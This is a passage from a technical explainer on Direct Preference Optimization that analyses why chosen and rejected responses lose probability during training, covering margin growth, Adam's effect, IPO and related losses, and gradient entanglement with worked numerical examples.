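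The second theorem covers a prompt with many pairs. Every response gets a total w_i, which starts at zero, goes up by 1 − κ for each pair in which the response was chosen, and goes down by 1 − κ for each pair in which it was rejected. With γ = ηg², the change in plain probability after one pass over the data is

Δπ(y_i | x) = γ π(y_i | x) (w_i − w̄), where w̄ = Σ_j w_j π(y_j | x).

The theorem also assumes that the responses in the dataset come from a uniform distribution. The calculation adds up the contributions of all pairs at the model's starting point instead of updating the model after each pair. Dividing the change in probability by π(y_i | x) gives the change in log-probability, γ(w_i − w̄). A response, even a chosen one, therefore becomes more likely only if its total w_i is above the average w̄, which gives more weight to likely responses.

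In an invented example, response A has a probability of 0.60 and beats C, D and E, while response B beats F. B, C, D, E and F each have a probability of 0.05, and responses outside the dataset share the remaining 0.15. At the first step every margin is zero, so κ is 0.5 for each pair and w̄ is 0.825.

| Response | Probability | Total w | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +1.5 | +0.675γ |
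| B | 0.05 | +0.5 | −0.325γ |
| C, D and E, each | 0.05 | −0.5 | −1.325γ |
| F | 0.05 | −0.5 | −1.325γ |

B becomes less likely even though it won its only comparison and its margin over F grows by γ. This is likelihood displacement in a model whose responses share only the softmax denominator. B's logit goes up, but A's goes up three times as much, and because A is so likely, the denominator grows by a larger factor than B's numerator.

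This mechanism requires at least one response with a substantial probability. It may matter for short answers, but in a dataset of long responses w̄ is close to zero, so every response with a positive total gains probability. The mechanism also requires more than one pair per prompt, and Tunstall and colleagues built only one from each UltraFeedback prompt when they trained Zephyr.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. According to their theorem, a response becomes more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict. This difference in shares, multiplied by the number of comparisons, equals w_i. But the theorem omits the average, w̄, so it would wrongly predict a gain for B, which won all its comparisons when the model predicted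 half.

Kim and colleagues' experiments on a language model fit the theorem for a single pair. After one gradient step, the chosen response was more likely, the rejected one was less likely, and most other responses had hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to semantic correlations between responses, which cause an update for one response to change others too.

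Ma and colleagues' theorems also cover balanced losses, which have equal derivatives for the two probabilities. According to their proof, each logit's change then contains an extra factor equal to the response's own probability, although the printed theorem omits it. If the chosen response had a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, a balanced loss would raise the chosen logit about 4.3 times as much as it lowered the rejected one. With the probabilities swapped, the rejected logit would fall about 4.3 times as much as the chosen one rose. A balanced loss therefore changes the likelier response's logit more, and that response is the chosen one only in some pairs.

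### The comparison with reward models

Yan and colleagues think alignment with a separate reward model works better than DPO partly because reward models lack the imbalance. As noted earlier, the two methods appear different here only because their gradients are taken with respect to different variables. If we differentiate a reward model's loss with respect to e^r instead of the reward r, the ratio of the chosen gradient to the rejected gradient is e^(−(r_w − r_l)) in magnitude, where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen reward is higher by 5, the ratio is about 1 to 148. The reward model now has the same kind of imbalance as DPO, although its training has not changed.

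Their experiments nevertheless found a difference. They trained a reward model and a DPO model from the same 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model on the same preference data, and measured how often each ranked held-out pairs correctly. The reward model's accuracy developed steadily, while the DPO model's fluctuated. The DPO model's accuracy also improved much more slowly after the second epoch (pass over the data), and they interpret this slowdown as overfitting. In a separate test of poem and slogan writing, a model trained with PPO scored higher than a DPO model on six of seven measures. But PPO also trains on fresh samples from the model, so this test can't isolate the effect of the loss.

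*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve unequal derivatives. It compares explicit reward models, which compute the reward from the network's internal representation of a response, with implicit ones, which use DPO's log-ratio. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same data and loss.

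For each kind of reward model, they calculated how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response, assuming for simplicity that the internal representations stay fixed. Both formulas have the probability that the model assigns to the wrong ordering as a factor. For an explicit reward model, the rest depends only on how similar the representations of the responses are. For an implicit one, it also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens. Each pair of token positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which involves no division by a probability. The coefficient can be negative when the tokens differ, so training can lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one but uses different words.

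Experiments by Razin, Lin and colleagues support this. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four hand-written expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy and the implicit ones fell to about 2%, so they almost always preferred the wrong response. When trained on UltraFeedback, implicit models were also less accurate than explicit ones on held-out pairs from the same dataset. But they were slightly better at recognising Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once, with 99.3% accuracy against 98.0%. These results don't directly explain the fluctuations that Yan and colleagues saw, but they show that two models trained with the same balanced loss can behave very differently because their rewards depend on the parameters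 in different ways.

### Relative rates of change

*AdaDPO*, from May 2026, contains the most careful defence of the gradient ratio. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues grant that the gradients are balanced in log-probabilities, but maintain that the imbalance in plain probabilities reflects the "differential rate of change" of the two probabilities during training. They infer from the 1 to 5 ratio for the pair with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 that the optimisation signal is five times stronger for the rejected response.

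This is correct as a statement about how the loss responds to equal absolute changes in the two probabilities. But the rates of change during training also depend on how much each step moves those probabilities. In the independent-logit model, a step changes the chosen response's probability 4.3 times as much as the rejected response's. For the rejected probability to fall five times as fast as the chosen one rises, the rejected log-probability would have to fall 25 times as fast as the chosen one rises. A real network could do this if the score vectors had suitable lengths and overlap, but the gradient ratio contains no information about either.

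If "relative" means relative to each response's current probability, the rates are the changes in log-probability. In the example, these are 0.92δ for the chosen response and 1.08δ for the rejected one, so the rejected response changes 17% faster.

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues also argue that DPO stops promoting the chosen response as the model becomes confident in it, because the derivative for that response shrinks as its probability grows. Something similar happens in the independent-logit model. When the chosen probability is 0.90 and the rejected probability is 0.05, the chosen log-probability rises by only 0.15δ per step, and the rise approaches zero as the chosen probability approaches 1. This can matter for single tokens, which often have probabilities above 0.9. A whole response of a few hundred tokens usually has a far lower probability, so this effect can't explain why DPO promotes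 it so little.

They treat likelihood displacement as a separate problem from gradient imbalance. Even if the rejected response's probability did fall much faster, this would not by itself make the chosen response's probability fall, because the lost probability has to go to other responses, which include the chosen one.

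## Why does the suppression of rejected responses not stop by itself?

If judges prefer the same response every time they compare a pair, no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss for that pair, because the loss approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. The gradient never reaches zero or changes sign, so training on that pair alone widens the margin for as long as it runs.

The margin goes to infinity as π(y_l | x) goes to zero, for any positive value of π(y_w | x). *Rethinking DPO* illustrates this with a contour map of the loss for a pair whose reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The loss is lowest along the edge of the map where the rejected probability is near zero. For this pair, the loss equals log(1 + (4π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x))^β), so every contour is a straight line through the origin. With β = 0.1, the loss takes the following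 values.

| π(y_w) | π(y_l) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.653 |
| 0.40 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0125 |
| 0.004 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0198 |

In the second row, the chosen response is as likely as it can be while the rejected one stays at 0.10, and the loss has fallen by only 6%. In the last row, the chosen response's probability has fallen by 99%, yet the loss is below 3% of its starting value. The chosen probability still affects the loss at any given rejected probability, but it can't keep the loss from approaching zero.

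A log-probability can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit. A chosen response that starts at −50 can therefore add at most 50 to the margin, while the rejected response can add any amount by falling. This ceiling explains why growth in the margin must eventually come from suppression, but not what happens early in training. A 200-token chosen response at −100 could add 100 to the margin by itself, more than twice the final margin in the Zephyr run.

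*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes the endpoint of this process for a model with one adjustable parameter per response and a dataset in which no response appears in two pairs. A policy reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has some probability above zero. This includes policies that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the training data. Fisch and colleagues consider these assumptions about the model and dataset fairly realistic, since datasets often have a single label per pair and models have billions of parameters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks. If a network can rank every pair in a finite dataset correctly, scaling up its logits pushes all the margins past any threshold.

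### How fast the margin grows

The independent-logit model shows how long this takes. Each gradient step moves the two logits apart by 2ηβσ(−βm), so if a step counts as η units of time, the margin follows the equation

dm/dt = 2βσ(−βm) = 2β / (1 + e^(βm)).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^(βm) and integrating from m = 0 gives

βm + e^(βm) − 1 = 2β²t.

When the margin is large, the exponential dominates the left side, so m ≈ (1/β) ln(2β²t). The margin grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of time. With β = 0.1:

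| Margin m | Time to reach it | Growth per time unit | Probability of the correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 23 | 564 | 0.018 | 90.9% |
| 46 | 5,150 | 0.0020 | 99.0% |
| 69 | 49,900 | 0.00020 | 99.9% |
| 92 | 495,000 | 0.000020 | 99.99% |

Suppression under DPO never stops in this model, but it slows down. Reaching a margin of 92 takes 96 times as long as reaching a margin of 46. *Rethinking DPO* warns of unbounded updates as the rejected probability approaches zero, but in this model the updates to the logits shrink towards zero.

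A smaller β makes training slower at first but delays the later slowdown. With β = 0.01, the margin takes about 5,220 time units to reach 46, almost the same as with β = 0.1. It reaches 92 at about 12,100 units, compared with 495,000 with β = 0.1. This fits what Fisch and colleagues concluded, that β can limit how fast the process runs but can't change where it ends.

In a real network trained on one pair, the squared length of s_w − s_l replaces the 2 in the equation for dm/dt. As long as that length stays below a fixed bound, the margin can't grow faster than logarithmically. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) found similarly slow progress in logistic regression on linearly separable data, where the classifier's direction approaches its final value with an error that shrinks only as 1/log t.

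### How Adam weakens the slowdown

These rates assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant ε. If the gradients shrink by a factor of 100, the numerator and denominator both shrink, so the step stays about the same size.

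In an idealised version of the independent-logit model, Adam moves each logit by η at every step, however small the saturation weight has become, so the margin grows at a constant rate. Going from 46 to 92 takes as long as going from 0 to 46, whereas with gradient descent the second interval takes about 95 times as long as the first. Adam's constant rate lasts until the gradient is about as small as ε. With β = 0.1 and Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch, this happens at a margin of about 161. Gradient descent would need about 490 million time units to reach that margin.

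Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, prove that Adam goes through these two phases when it trains a linear classifier on the whole dataset at each step with decreasing step sizes. While the gradients are large relative to ε, the updates depend mainly on the gradients' signs. Later the updates become proportional to the gradients, and the distance the weights travel grows only logarithmically with the sum of the step sizes. For Adam without ε, *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that the classifier approaches its limiting direction in polynomial time under many learning-rate schedules, much faster than with gradient descent.

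The effect on DPO is probably smaller than in the idealised calculation. Adam's estimate of gradient size lags behind when gradients fall, which makes the steps smaller. Adam also rescales the combined gradient of a batch, not the gradient of each pair. If some pairs still have small margins, their gradients keep Adam's denominator large, and a pair with a wide margin contributes little to the update. Adam should therefore weaken the slowdown most when the model has fitted nearly every pair, for instance after many epochs on a small dataset.

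### Why the reference model doesn't hold the policy back

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why the KL penalty behind DPO becomes ineffective when preferences are nearly certain. If judges always prefer y₁ to y₂, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their preferences only with an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the optimal policy then gives y₂ a probability of zero for every finite β.

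The penalty's effect weakens well before preferences become certain. The reward gap must grow by 2.3 to raise the modelled preference from 99% to 99.9%, and the same increase would raise it from 50% to 91%.

Finite data can make preferences look certain when they aren't. If 80% of people would prefer y₁, three randomly chosen judges will all prefer it about 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the observed preference is always 100% for one of the two responses. The empirical optimum of DPO can therefore give a response zero probability even though many people would have preferred it.

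Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a policy with three possible actions, a, b and c, and one logit for each. In the data, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps with Adam, starting from equal probabilities. For every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always chose a. Action b ended with a probability near zero despite winning one of its two comparisons.

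A separately trained reward model has the same problem in principle. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows that once a reward model orders its training data correctly, multiplying all its rewards by a larger constant can keep lowering the loss, and that the same is true of DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the worst of this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The KL penalty in the second stage then only has to counter a finite reward. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

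### Conflicting labels and finite targets

The loss does have a finite minimum if judges disagree about a pair. Suppose a fraction p of them prefer y₁ to y₂, and let m be the margin in favour of y₁. The average loss is

−p log σ(βm) − (1 − p) log σ(−βm),

and its derivative with respect to m is β(σ(βm) − p). This is zero when σ(βm) = p, or

m = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for any predictor trained with this loss. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to show that finite optimal rewards exist if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the best margin is 13.9 if 80% of judges agree and 46 if 99% agree. Once the margin exceeds its best value, the minority's labels reduce it more strongly than the majority's labels increase it.

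A cycle of preferences has a similar effect, even if judges label each pair only once. If a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, the three margins must add up to zero, because each response's log-ratio appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The loss is then lowest when all three margins are zero. Zephyr's data has only one pair per prompt, with one label, so neither disagreement nor a cycle can arise within a prompt. Opposite labels on similar pairs from different prompts could still limit the margins, but only if the network can't tell the pairs apart well enough to fit both.

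Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a loss that has a finite minimum without any disagreement. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared error:

L_IPO = (m − 1/(2β))²

The β in this formula is called τ in the IPO paper. The target margin is 5 for β = 0.1 and 50 for β = 0.01. If a margin exceeds its target, the gradient changes sign and the next update reduces the margin. In the paper's example with two actions, where one always wins, DPO converges to choosing the winner 100% of the time for every β. IPO, starting from equal probabilities, chooses it 99.3% of the time for β = 0.1, 62% for β = 1 and 51% for β = 10. So with IPO, β does control the distance from the reference model.

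The drawback is that every pair has the same target, βm = 1/2, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry preference of only 62%. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal for pairs with a smaller true reward difference and weakens it for pairs with a clear winner. Fisch and colleagues give each pair its own target by first training a reward model and then fitting the policy's implicit reward gaps to the reward model's. These targets are finite because the reward model gives finite rewards.

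### What a finite margin leaves undetermined

Even a loss with a finite target doesn't determine how likely each response is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says IPO's squared error keeps the log-ratio between the two responses close to its reference value, which minimising the DPO loss doesn't do. But as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, IPO doesn't keep each response's probability close to its own reference value.

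Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, using an example with three responses, of which only y₁ and y₂ appear in the data. Suppose the reference model gives all three the same probability, y₁ always beats y₂, and β is 1. The IPO loss is then lowest when π(y₁) is about 1.65 times π(y₂). Probabilities of 0.33, 0.20 and 0.47 achieve this, but so do 0.0033, 0.0020 and 0.9947, where both responses in the data have probabilities near zero.

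Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination, and trace it to a regulariser concealed in the DPO loss. For a single pair, their decomposition amounts to

−log σ(βm) = −βm/2 + D(m) + log 2,

where D(m) is the KL divergence between a 50–50 preference and the preference σ(βm) that the policy predicts. The derivative of −βm/2 is constant, so this term widens the margin with a fixed force of β/2. D(m) is the regulariser and pulls the margin back towards zero with a force of β(σ(βm) − 1/2), which approaches β/2 but never reaches it. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 46, the two forces are 0.0500 and 0.0490. Their difference, 0.0010, is the saturation weight.

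The complete regulariser compares all possible responses to a prompt with one another, and it is zero only if the policy equals the reference model. DPO evaluates it only on the labelled pair, where it depends only on the margin. Guo and colleagues prove that with the complete regulariser, any optimum multiplies the reference probabilities of all unlabelled responses by the same constant C. The factor is above C for preferred responses and below C for dispreferred ones. If a prompt has only one pair, the chosen response must end up more likely than under the reference model, because it has the largest factor and the average of all the factors, weighted by the reference probabilities, is 1.

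Comparing all possible responses takes too much computation, so Guo and colleagues group the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response", which has all the probability not assigned to the labelled ones. One version of their method is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons between the hyper response and each labelled response, all recorded as ties. Like conflicting labels, these ties guarantee a finite optimum. Guo and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with β = 0.1 on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With DPO, the model's responses became much longer during training and won fewer comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses. With their method, response length and win rate stayed roughly constant.

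Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the fault in the KL divergence itself. It belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) f(t), where t = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

For the KL divergence, f(t) is t log t. Repeating the DPO derivation with another function f gives the loss −log σ(βf′(x₁) − βf′(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are again the two responses' probabilities divided by their reference values. Pipano and colleagues show that, for smooth functions whose slope has a limit at zero, this derivation works only if f′(t) goes to −∞ as t goes to 0. This condition ensures that the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability.

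They also prove that the same loss follows from a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose f is lowest at some c no greater than 1, and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it. Every solution to this problem then reduces the responses in the dataset to at most c times their reference probability. For the KL divergence, f is t log t, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, and c is 1/e, or about 0.37. This function is negative between 0 and 1, so a penalty that covers only a few responses can reward making them less likely. To avoid this, f must be lowest at 1 or above.

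A factor of 1/e lowers a log-probability by only 1, whereas the chosen log-probability in the Zephyr run fell by about 45. The result guarantees some displacement in that second problem, but it doesn't account for the size of the fall. Nor would meeting both conditions end the suppression of rejected responses. Because f′(x₂) goes to −∞ as x₂ goes to 0, the loss still approaches zero for any fixed x₁. (Bounded-DPO, the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, removes this possibility by limiting how much a falling rejected probability can lower the loss.)

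Pipano and colleagues tested a loss called SquaredPO, which uses f(t) = (log t)²/2 and meets both conditions. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs to summarise Reddit posts. Chosen responses still lost probability, but much less than with DPO. This is consistent with their caution that they had proved their condition necessary but not sufficient. After one epoch, the DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons with the reference model, and the SquaredPO model won 50.8%. After four epochs, the DPO model won 34.7% and the SquaredPO model won 51.0%.

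Of the chosen responses that became less likely during the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.6% and 1.6%, so even with DPO most of these responses regained some probability in at least one later epoch.

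## How can the margin grow while both responses become less likely?

In the independent-logit model, a DPO step on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely. In a real network, the step can make the chosen response less likely, because both responses depend on the same parameters and a change that lowers the rejected log-probability also changes the chosen one. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) calls this dependence gradient entanglement and derives the condition under which both responses become less likely.

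### One update, two log-probabilities

A step of gradient descent on one pair changes the parameters by ηβσ(−βm)(s_w − s_l). If the step is small, the log-probability of any response changes by the dot product of that response's score vector with this change. Writing C for ηβσ(−βm), we get

Δ log π(y_w | x) ≈ C(‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l)

Δ log π(y_l | x) ≈ C(s_w·s_l − ‖s_l‖²)

Δm ≈ C‖s_w − s_l‖²

The third line is the first minus the second. Multiplying each of the first two lines by the probability of its response gives the formulas of Jian and colleagues quoted earlier. Chen and colleagues prove a continuous-time version for any loss that depends only on the two log-probabilities. In their version, d_w multiplies s_w and d_l multiplies s_l. DPO is the case where d_w and d_l both equal the saturation weight.

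The chosen response gains ‖s_w‖² from its own half of the update and loses s_w·s_l from the half that suppresses the rejected response. Chen and colleagues call the second term coupling drag. The margin can't shrink, because a squared length is never negative, but the chosen response becomes less likely whenever s_w·s_l is greater than ‖s_w‖². If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two score vectors, this condition becomes

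ρ‖s_l‖ > ‖s_w‖.

A cosine is at most 1, so the rejected score vector must be longer than the chosen one. The rejected response's log-probability then also falls, and it falls by more than the chosen response's because the margin still grows.

Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and their cosine is 0.6. The dot product is 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In units of C, the chosen log-probability changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, the rejected one by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, and the margin by +2.6. Other lengths and angles give other outcomes:

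| Length of s_w | Length of s_l | Cosine | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +5.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | +1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 | +2.6 |

The fifth row shows that overlap alone doesn't make both responses less likely. When the two vectors are equally long, even a cosine of 0.9 only slows the chosen response's rise and the rejected response's fall. In the last row, the chosen vector is longer and both responses become more likely.

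C affects the speed of all three changes but not their direction, so neither β nor the current margin can turn a rise into a fall within a single step. The gradient ratio for plain probabilities plays no part in any of the three. The same condition applies to IPO as long as the margin is below its target, because IPO's gradient contains the same difference s_w − s_l. (A loss that gives s_w a large enough extra weight can prevent the fall.)

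### Updates from other pairs

The condition describes how an update on one pair affects that pair's own two responses. In the Zephyr run, the rejected log-probability fell by 83 and the chosen one by 45, a ratio of about 1.84. If a single pair with fixed score vectors produced falls in the ratio R, the cosine between those vectors would have to be at least 2√R/(1 + R), which is about 0.95 here. Two different answers to the same prompt would need almost parallel gradients.

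But those figures are averages over evaluation pairs, which the model didn't train on, so updates from other pairs must have caused the whole change. Jian and colleagues give the first-order effect on any other response to the same prompt, and the same calculation works across prompts. If a response has score vector s, an update on a training pair changes its log-probability by

C(s·s_w − s·s_l).

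An update on a training pair makes a response less likely if the response's score vector overlaps more with the pair's rejected score vector than with its chosen one. Over a whole dataset, a chosen response can therefore lose more probability from updates on other pairs than it gains from its own. This probably lowered the probability of many of the chosen responses in Kim and colleagues' batch experiment.

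### Where unequal lengths come from

Chen and colleagues report that the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients is typically positive during preference training, so some overlap is normal. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the overlap to the prompt and the vocabulary representations that both responses share. Response pairs that differ in only a few tokens overlap more. When the gradients overlap, whether the chosen response becomes less likely depends on the lengths of the two gradients.

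For a single token, the gradient with respect to the logits has the entries given earlier: 1 − π_y for the token itself, where π_y is its probability, and −π_j for every other token j. Its squared length is

(1 − π_y)² + Σ_{j≠y} π_j² = 1 − 2π_y + Σ_j π_j².

| Token's probability | Remaining probability | Length of the token's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Spread over many tokens | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Spread over many tokens | 0.50 |
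| 0.01 | Spread over many tokens | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 on one other token, the rest spread | 1.34 |

The length of a token's score always lies between 1 − π_y and √2(1 − π_y). Unlikely tokens therefore have the longest scores, especially when the model is confident in a different token. *GAW-PO* (2026) measures size by summing the absolute values of the score's entries, which gives exactly 2(1 − π_y). It points out that a few unlikely tokens therefore dominate the gradient of a whole response.

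The lengths in the table are for gradients with respect to the logits, whereas s_w and s_l are gradients with respect to the parameters. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, derives the gradient for the network's output layer, which is the logit gradient multiplied by the hidden state (the network's internal representation of the text so far). This gradient's length is the length in the table times the length of the hidden state.

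*ConfPO* (Yoon et al., 2025) measured parameter gradients while training the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Less likely tokens tended to have larger gradients, in both chosen and rejected responses and throughout training. For example, the tokenizer splits the number 22 into two tokens. The first 2 may be hard to predict, but the second is easy to predict and adds little to the gradient.

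SFT on the chosen responses can therefore create the imbalance before DPO begins. Take two responses, each with 100 equally likely tokens and a total log-probability of −50. Each token has a probability of about 0.61, so 1 − p is 0.39. Suppose SFT raises the chosen response to −25 and leaves the rejected one at −50. For the chosen tokens, 1 − p drops to 0.22. If the length of each response's score vector changes in proportion to 1 − p, s_l is now 1.78 times as long as s_w. Multiplying this ratio by a cosine of 0.6 gives 1.07, which exceeds 1, so the chosen response loses probability from the first DPO step.

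Suppression can widen the difference further, because it makes the rejected tokens less likely and their scores longer. Suppression alone would take much longer to create the difference. If both responses started DPO at a log-probability of −50 with the same cosine, and the length of s_w stayed fixed, the chosen response would gain probability until the rejected one had fallen to about −107. By then the margin would be at least 57, and with β = 0.1 the saturation weight would be below 1% of its starting value. The chosen response's probability rises and then falls in this example, as it did in the run that Jian and colleagues tracked. Their run may have reached the turning point sooner, since the chosen tokens also become more likely during the rise, which shortens s_w.

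Other factors can make a joint fall in probability more or less likely. Longer responses tend to have longer score vectors, so a joint fall is less likely in datasets where most chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones. It is also less likely when the model starts out giving the rejected response the higher probability per token. It is more likely when the rejected responses are off-policy and the model would hardly ever write them, because their score vectors are long from the start. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often longer than the chosen one in their experiments.

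### Which tokens pull the chosen response down

Two similar responses usually have many tokens in common, but not all of these affect the chosen response in the same way. Take these two responses from the experiments of Yuan and colleagues:

- It has a **positive** sentiment based on my judgement.
- It has a **negative** sentiment based on my judgement.

The model predicts "It has a" from the same preceding text in both responses, so those three words contribute the same gradient to s_w and s_l, which cancels in s_w − s_l. The gradients from words after the difference don't fully cancel, because the model predicts "sentiment" after "positive" in one response and after "negative" in the other. The two gradients may be similar, but the probabilities and hidden states differ.

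Yuan and colleagues work this out for two responses of equal length that differ in one token. They give each position its own logits, and they treat the logits at a later position as if the same update moved them equally in both responses. Let p be the token probabilities at some later position of the chosen response, q the probabilities at the same position of the rejected one, and y the token that both responses have there. After one DPO step, the log-probabilities of the chosen response's tokens change as follows, in units of C:

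| Position | Change in the chosen token's log-probability |
|---|---|
| Before the difference | 0 |
| At the difference | 1 − (probability of chosen token − probability of rejected token) |
| After the difference | (1 − p_y)(q_y − p_y) − Σ_{j≠y} p_j(q_j − p_j) |

The second row is never negative and matches the 1 − d of the independent-logit model. Its sign is wrong in the printed theorem but correct in the proof. The third row is zero or negative if the shared token is at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and every other token is no more likely in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on a DPO variant, and it makes sense for a model that has learned to continue chosen responses better than rejected ones.

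In an invented example, the shared token has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one, and one other token has the remaining probability. The gradients of the shared token's log-probability with respect to the two logits are (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. They point in the same direction, but the rejected response's gradient is four times as large. One step lowers the token's log-probability by 0.06 in the chosen response and by 0.24 in the rejected one, so the margin grows by 0.18.

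If the two differing tokens were equally likely, the chosen response would gain 1.0 at that position and the rejected one would lose 1.0. Canceling the chosen response's gain would take 17 later tokens like this one. The chosen response would then lose 0.02 in total and the rejected one 5.08, so the margin would grow by 5.06. Most of that growth would come from words that both responses contain.

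The number of shared tokens poorly predicts the size of the effect. If the shared token had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 instead, the chosen response would lose only 0.0002 at that position, and it would take 5,000 such tokens to cancel the same gain. Shared tokens have this effect when the earlier difference makes them harder to predict in the rejected response. If it makes them harder to predict in the chosen response, both responses gain probability at those positions.

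The zero for the shared prefix also depends on the simplified model. Yuan and colleagues show this in an appendix, for a network that trains only its last layer on two responses that differ only in their final token. The prefix's terms still cancel in the update, but the final token's update changes weights that the prefix also uses. Let h be the hidden state at the final position. If the plausible tokens there are equally likely, the final token adds ‖h‖² to the chosen log-probability and subtracts the same amount from the rejected one. The prefix's log-probability changes by the same amount in both responses. If that change is larger in magnitude than ‖h‖², both responses move in the same direction, which is more likely with a long prefix.

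### A test with short sentiment labels

To test these predictions, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response the opposite one. They varied the wording around the label:

| Wording of a correct answer | Chosen log-probability during DPO |
|---|---|
| Positive. | Rose |
| Positive sentiment. | Fell |
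| Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |

The cosine between s_w and s_l soon became negative for the one-word answers. This fits their theory, in which two different one-token answers have a cosine of −1/(M − 1) if the model assigns equal probability to M tokens. With a suffix, the cosine was positive, and it was larger for the longer suffix. In the fourth version, which had a prefix as well as a suffix, they compared the gradients token by token. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while the gradients for some of the words that both responses shared had a cosine close to 1.

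However, in both versions with only a suffix, the measured s_w·s_l did not exceed ‖s_w‖², so by the equations the chosen response should have become more likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Updates from other pairs may also have contributed, because all the tweets share the same two possible answers. An answer that is chosen for one tweet is rejected for another, and each update affects both. The experiment supports the claim that shared later words lower the chosen log-probability, but it doesn't confirm the exact threshold.

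### Does the chosen response fall because its gradient fades?

Yan and colleagues give a different explanation for why both probabilities fall. They argue that once the rejected response's probability is nearly zero, the gradient stops pushing the chosen response's probability up. That probability is then likely to fall too, because the two responses often share tokens and patterns.

The first half of this account doesn't fit the equations. The fading comes from the saturation weight, which is part of C and so weakens the promotion of the chosen response and the drag from the rejected one equally. It can slow a rise in the chosen response's likelihood but can't turn it into a fall.

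The chosen response's own gradient can also fade, because s_w becomes shorter as the chosen tokens become more likely. This can be enough to make the chosen response lose probability, but it requires that probability to rise first, whereas Yan and colleagues hold it fixed and let the rejected probability go to zero. The second half of their account is more accurate. The two responses do have to overlap, but the rejected score vector must also be longer than the chosen one, and a shared prefix doesn't have the same effect as shared words after the responses diverge.

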